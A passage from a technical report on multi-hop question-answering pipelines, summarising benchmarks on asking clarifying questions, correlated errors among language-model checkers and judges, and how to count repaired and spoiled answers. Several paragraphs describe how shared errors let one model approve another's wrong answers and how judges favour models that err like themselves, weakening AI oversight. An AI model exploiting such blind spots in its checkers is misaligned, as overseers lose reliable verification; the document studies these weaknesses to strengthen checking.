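A later benchmark, *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026), places the ambiguity inside a multi-step search, where it can affect the bridge entity. It uses 211 multi-hop questions, mostly in Chinese, with one to three steps reworded so that several candidates fit or the description is false. Of the 463 resulting ambiguities, 38% concerned which entity was meant. A simulated user gave a clue when the agent asked a suitable question. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers,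 first with no mention of ambiguity and then with a prompt to watch for it and ask.

| Model | No mention of ambiguity | Prompt to ask when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 43.1 | 50.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.8 | 38.9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 12.3 | 14.6 |
| Average of ten models | 28.6 | 33.7 |

The prompt raised the average F1 for detecting ambiguity from 45.3% to 64.9%, but raised answer accuracy by only five points. With the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 detected more ambiguities and completed more of the intermediate steps, yet got slightly fewer final answers right, though a difference that small could be due to chance.

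Writing a good question was rarely the main difficulty. Without the prompt, Qwen3.6-Max asked almost no questions, but 95% of those it did ask were suitable. Tao and colleagues found that models commonly failed by searching further instead of asking, which often led to fewer right answers than guessing. Inspectors whose only response to doubt is another search may have the same problem.

A system can avoid the interruption by giving both birthplaces and labeling each with its film. This can work for a single ambiguous name, although GPT-4 often left out entities or failed to label them in the *AmbigDocs* tests. Over several hops, the number of chains to search and check multiplies, so three possible bridge entities at each of two steps would make nine chains.

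### Using a different model as the checker

Checking with a second model adds one model call per check but no searches. It helps less the more often the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a separate leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

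Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even across companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. A designer who replaces the checker with a rival company's best model may therefore gain less independence than expected.

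Shared errors make checking less reliable. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, and this marked a wrong answer as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade free-text answers from other models without a reference answer. The judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after accounting for each model's accuracy. If two models take *Crash* to be the 2004 film, one will probably approve the other's answer.

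*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Those tests mostly concern what models know, whereas an inspector judges whether a text supports a claim. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied something closer, which was whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences. Kohli converted the correlation between their errors into a number of independent votes,

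n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With φ at 0.391, nine judges are worth 2.2 independent votes, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

For a system that adds one checker to its Solver, k is 2 and the pair is worth 1.4 votes. The choice of model matters somewhat, because correlations between pairs ranged from 0.161 to 0.603, so a pair is worth between 1.7 and 1.2 votes. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. A few of these errors may be defensible readings, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer and the annotators were divided on some items.

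*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two copies of a model that differed only in training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a different model helps, but the two models still share many errors.

New evidence can improve accuracy more than another model's vote. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, had seven models vote on whether computer programs were correct, then replaced one vote with the result of running about a fifth of each program's tests. A single vote can change the outcome only when the original count is 4 to 3. In those cases, replacing a randomly chosen vote raised accuracy by 11 points on the main benchmarks. Always replacing a vote from the majority side in those cases raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, but using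 the tests alone gave 87.6%.

The tests were an unusually good source because Shu took them from the same set that defined a correct program. Even so, the result suggests how to combine these remedies. If a search for rival answers finds a film that fits the question better, it should be able to overrule the checkers instead of counting as one more vote.

A different checker may also seem better only because it is stricter. *Verification Mirage* accounts for this. It looks only at wrong answers, so every acceptance is a false one, and estimates how much more readily a model accepts its own errors than other models' errors, after adjusting for how lenient the model is and how convincing each model's errors are. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) usefully separates results for models checking their own work, that of related models, and that of unrelated models.

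### Counting repaired and spoiled answers

Any of these remedies can cause errors on questions the pipeline had answered correctly. A checker may reject a true claim because a page omits the film's year, a rival search may introduce a namesake that confuses the Solver, and a linker may replace the right person with a more famous one. Average accuracy hides these new errors, so a trial should compare each question's answer before and after the remedy.

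| Before | Right after | Wrong after | Refusal or question to the user after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Kept | Spoiled | Needless refusal or question |
| Wrong | Repaired | Missed | Error avoided, but no answer yet |

A remedy's net gain is the number of answers it repairs minus the number it spoils and the number of right answers lost to refusals. PRISMA repaired 13 answers and spoiled two, for a net gain of 11. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. A remedy that repaired 113 answers and spoiled 102 would have the same net gain, but 102 people would have lost a right answer, and the result would be much weaker evidence of a benefit.

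The measured gain from a remedy also depends on the baseline. Removing both of PRISMA's inspectors lowered exact match by 8.2 percentage points, but answers after repair scored just 2.2 points higher than answers before it. This is probably because the "before" answers had already benefited from the Context Inspector's extra searches. A trial of a rival search should therefore include a run of the whole system without that search. It should also record how many searches, seconds and questions to users the rival search adds for each repaired answer.

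Faulty gold answers can distort both columns. When Chen and colleagues examined 100 of RI²VER's answers that had been marked wrong on QAMPARI, only 38 were clearly wrong. The others were missing from the gold list, matched an answer on it under another name, or were more or less specific than the list required. A person should check every answer that changes, which is practical because usually few do.

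The choice of questions affects which remedies look good. A trial in which the little-known entity is always the right answer would reward a system that avoids famous people. Each ambiguous question should appear twice, once for a simulated user who means Haggis's *Crash* and once for a user who means Cronenberg's. A system that switches its answer from London to Toronto without asking which film the user means would then correct one answer and make the other wrong, for a net gain of zero. The trial also needs ordinary questions that fit only one entity, to reveal needless searches, clarifying questions and refusals.
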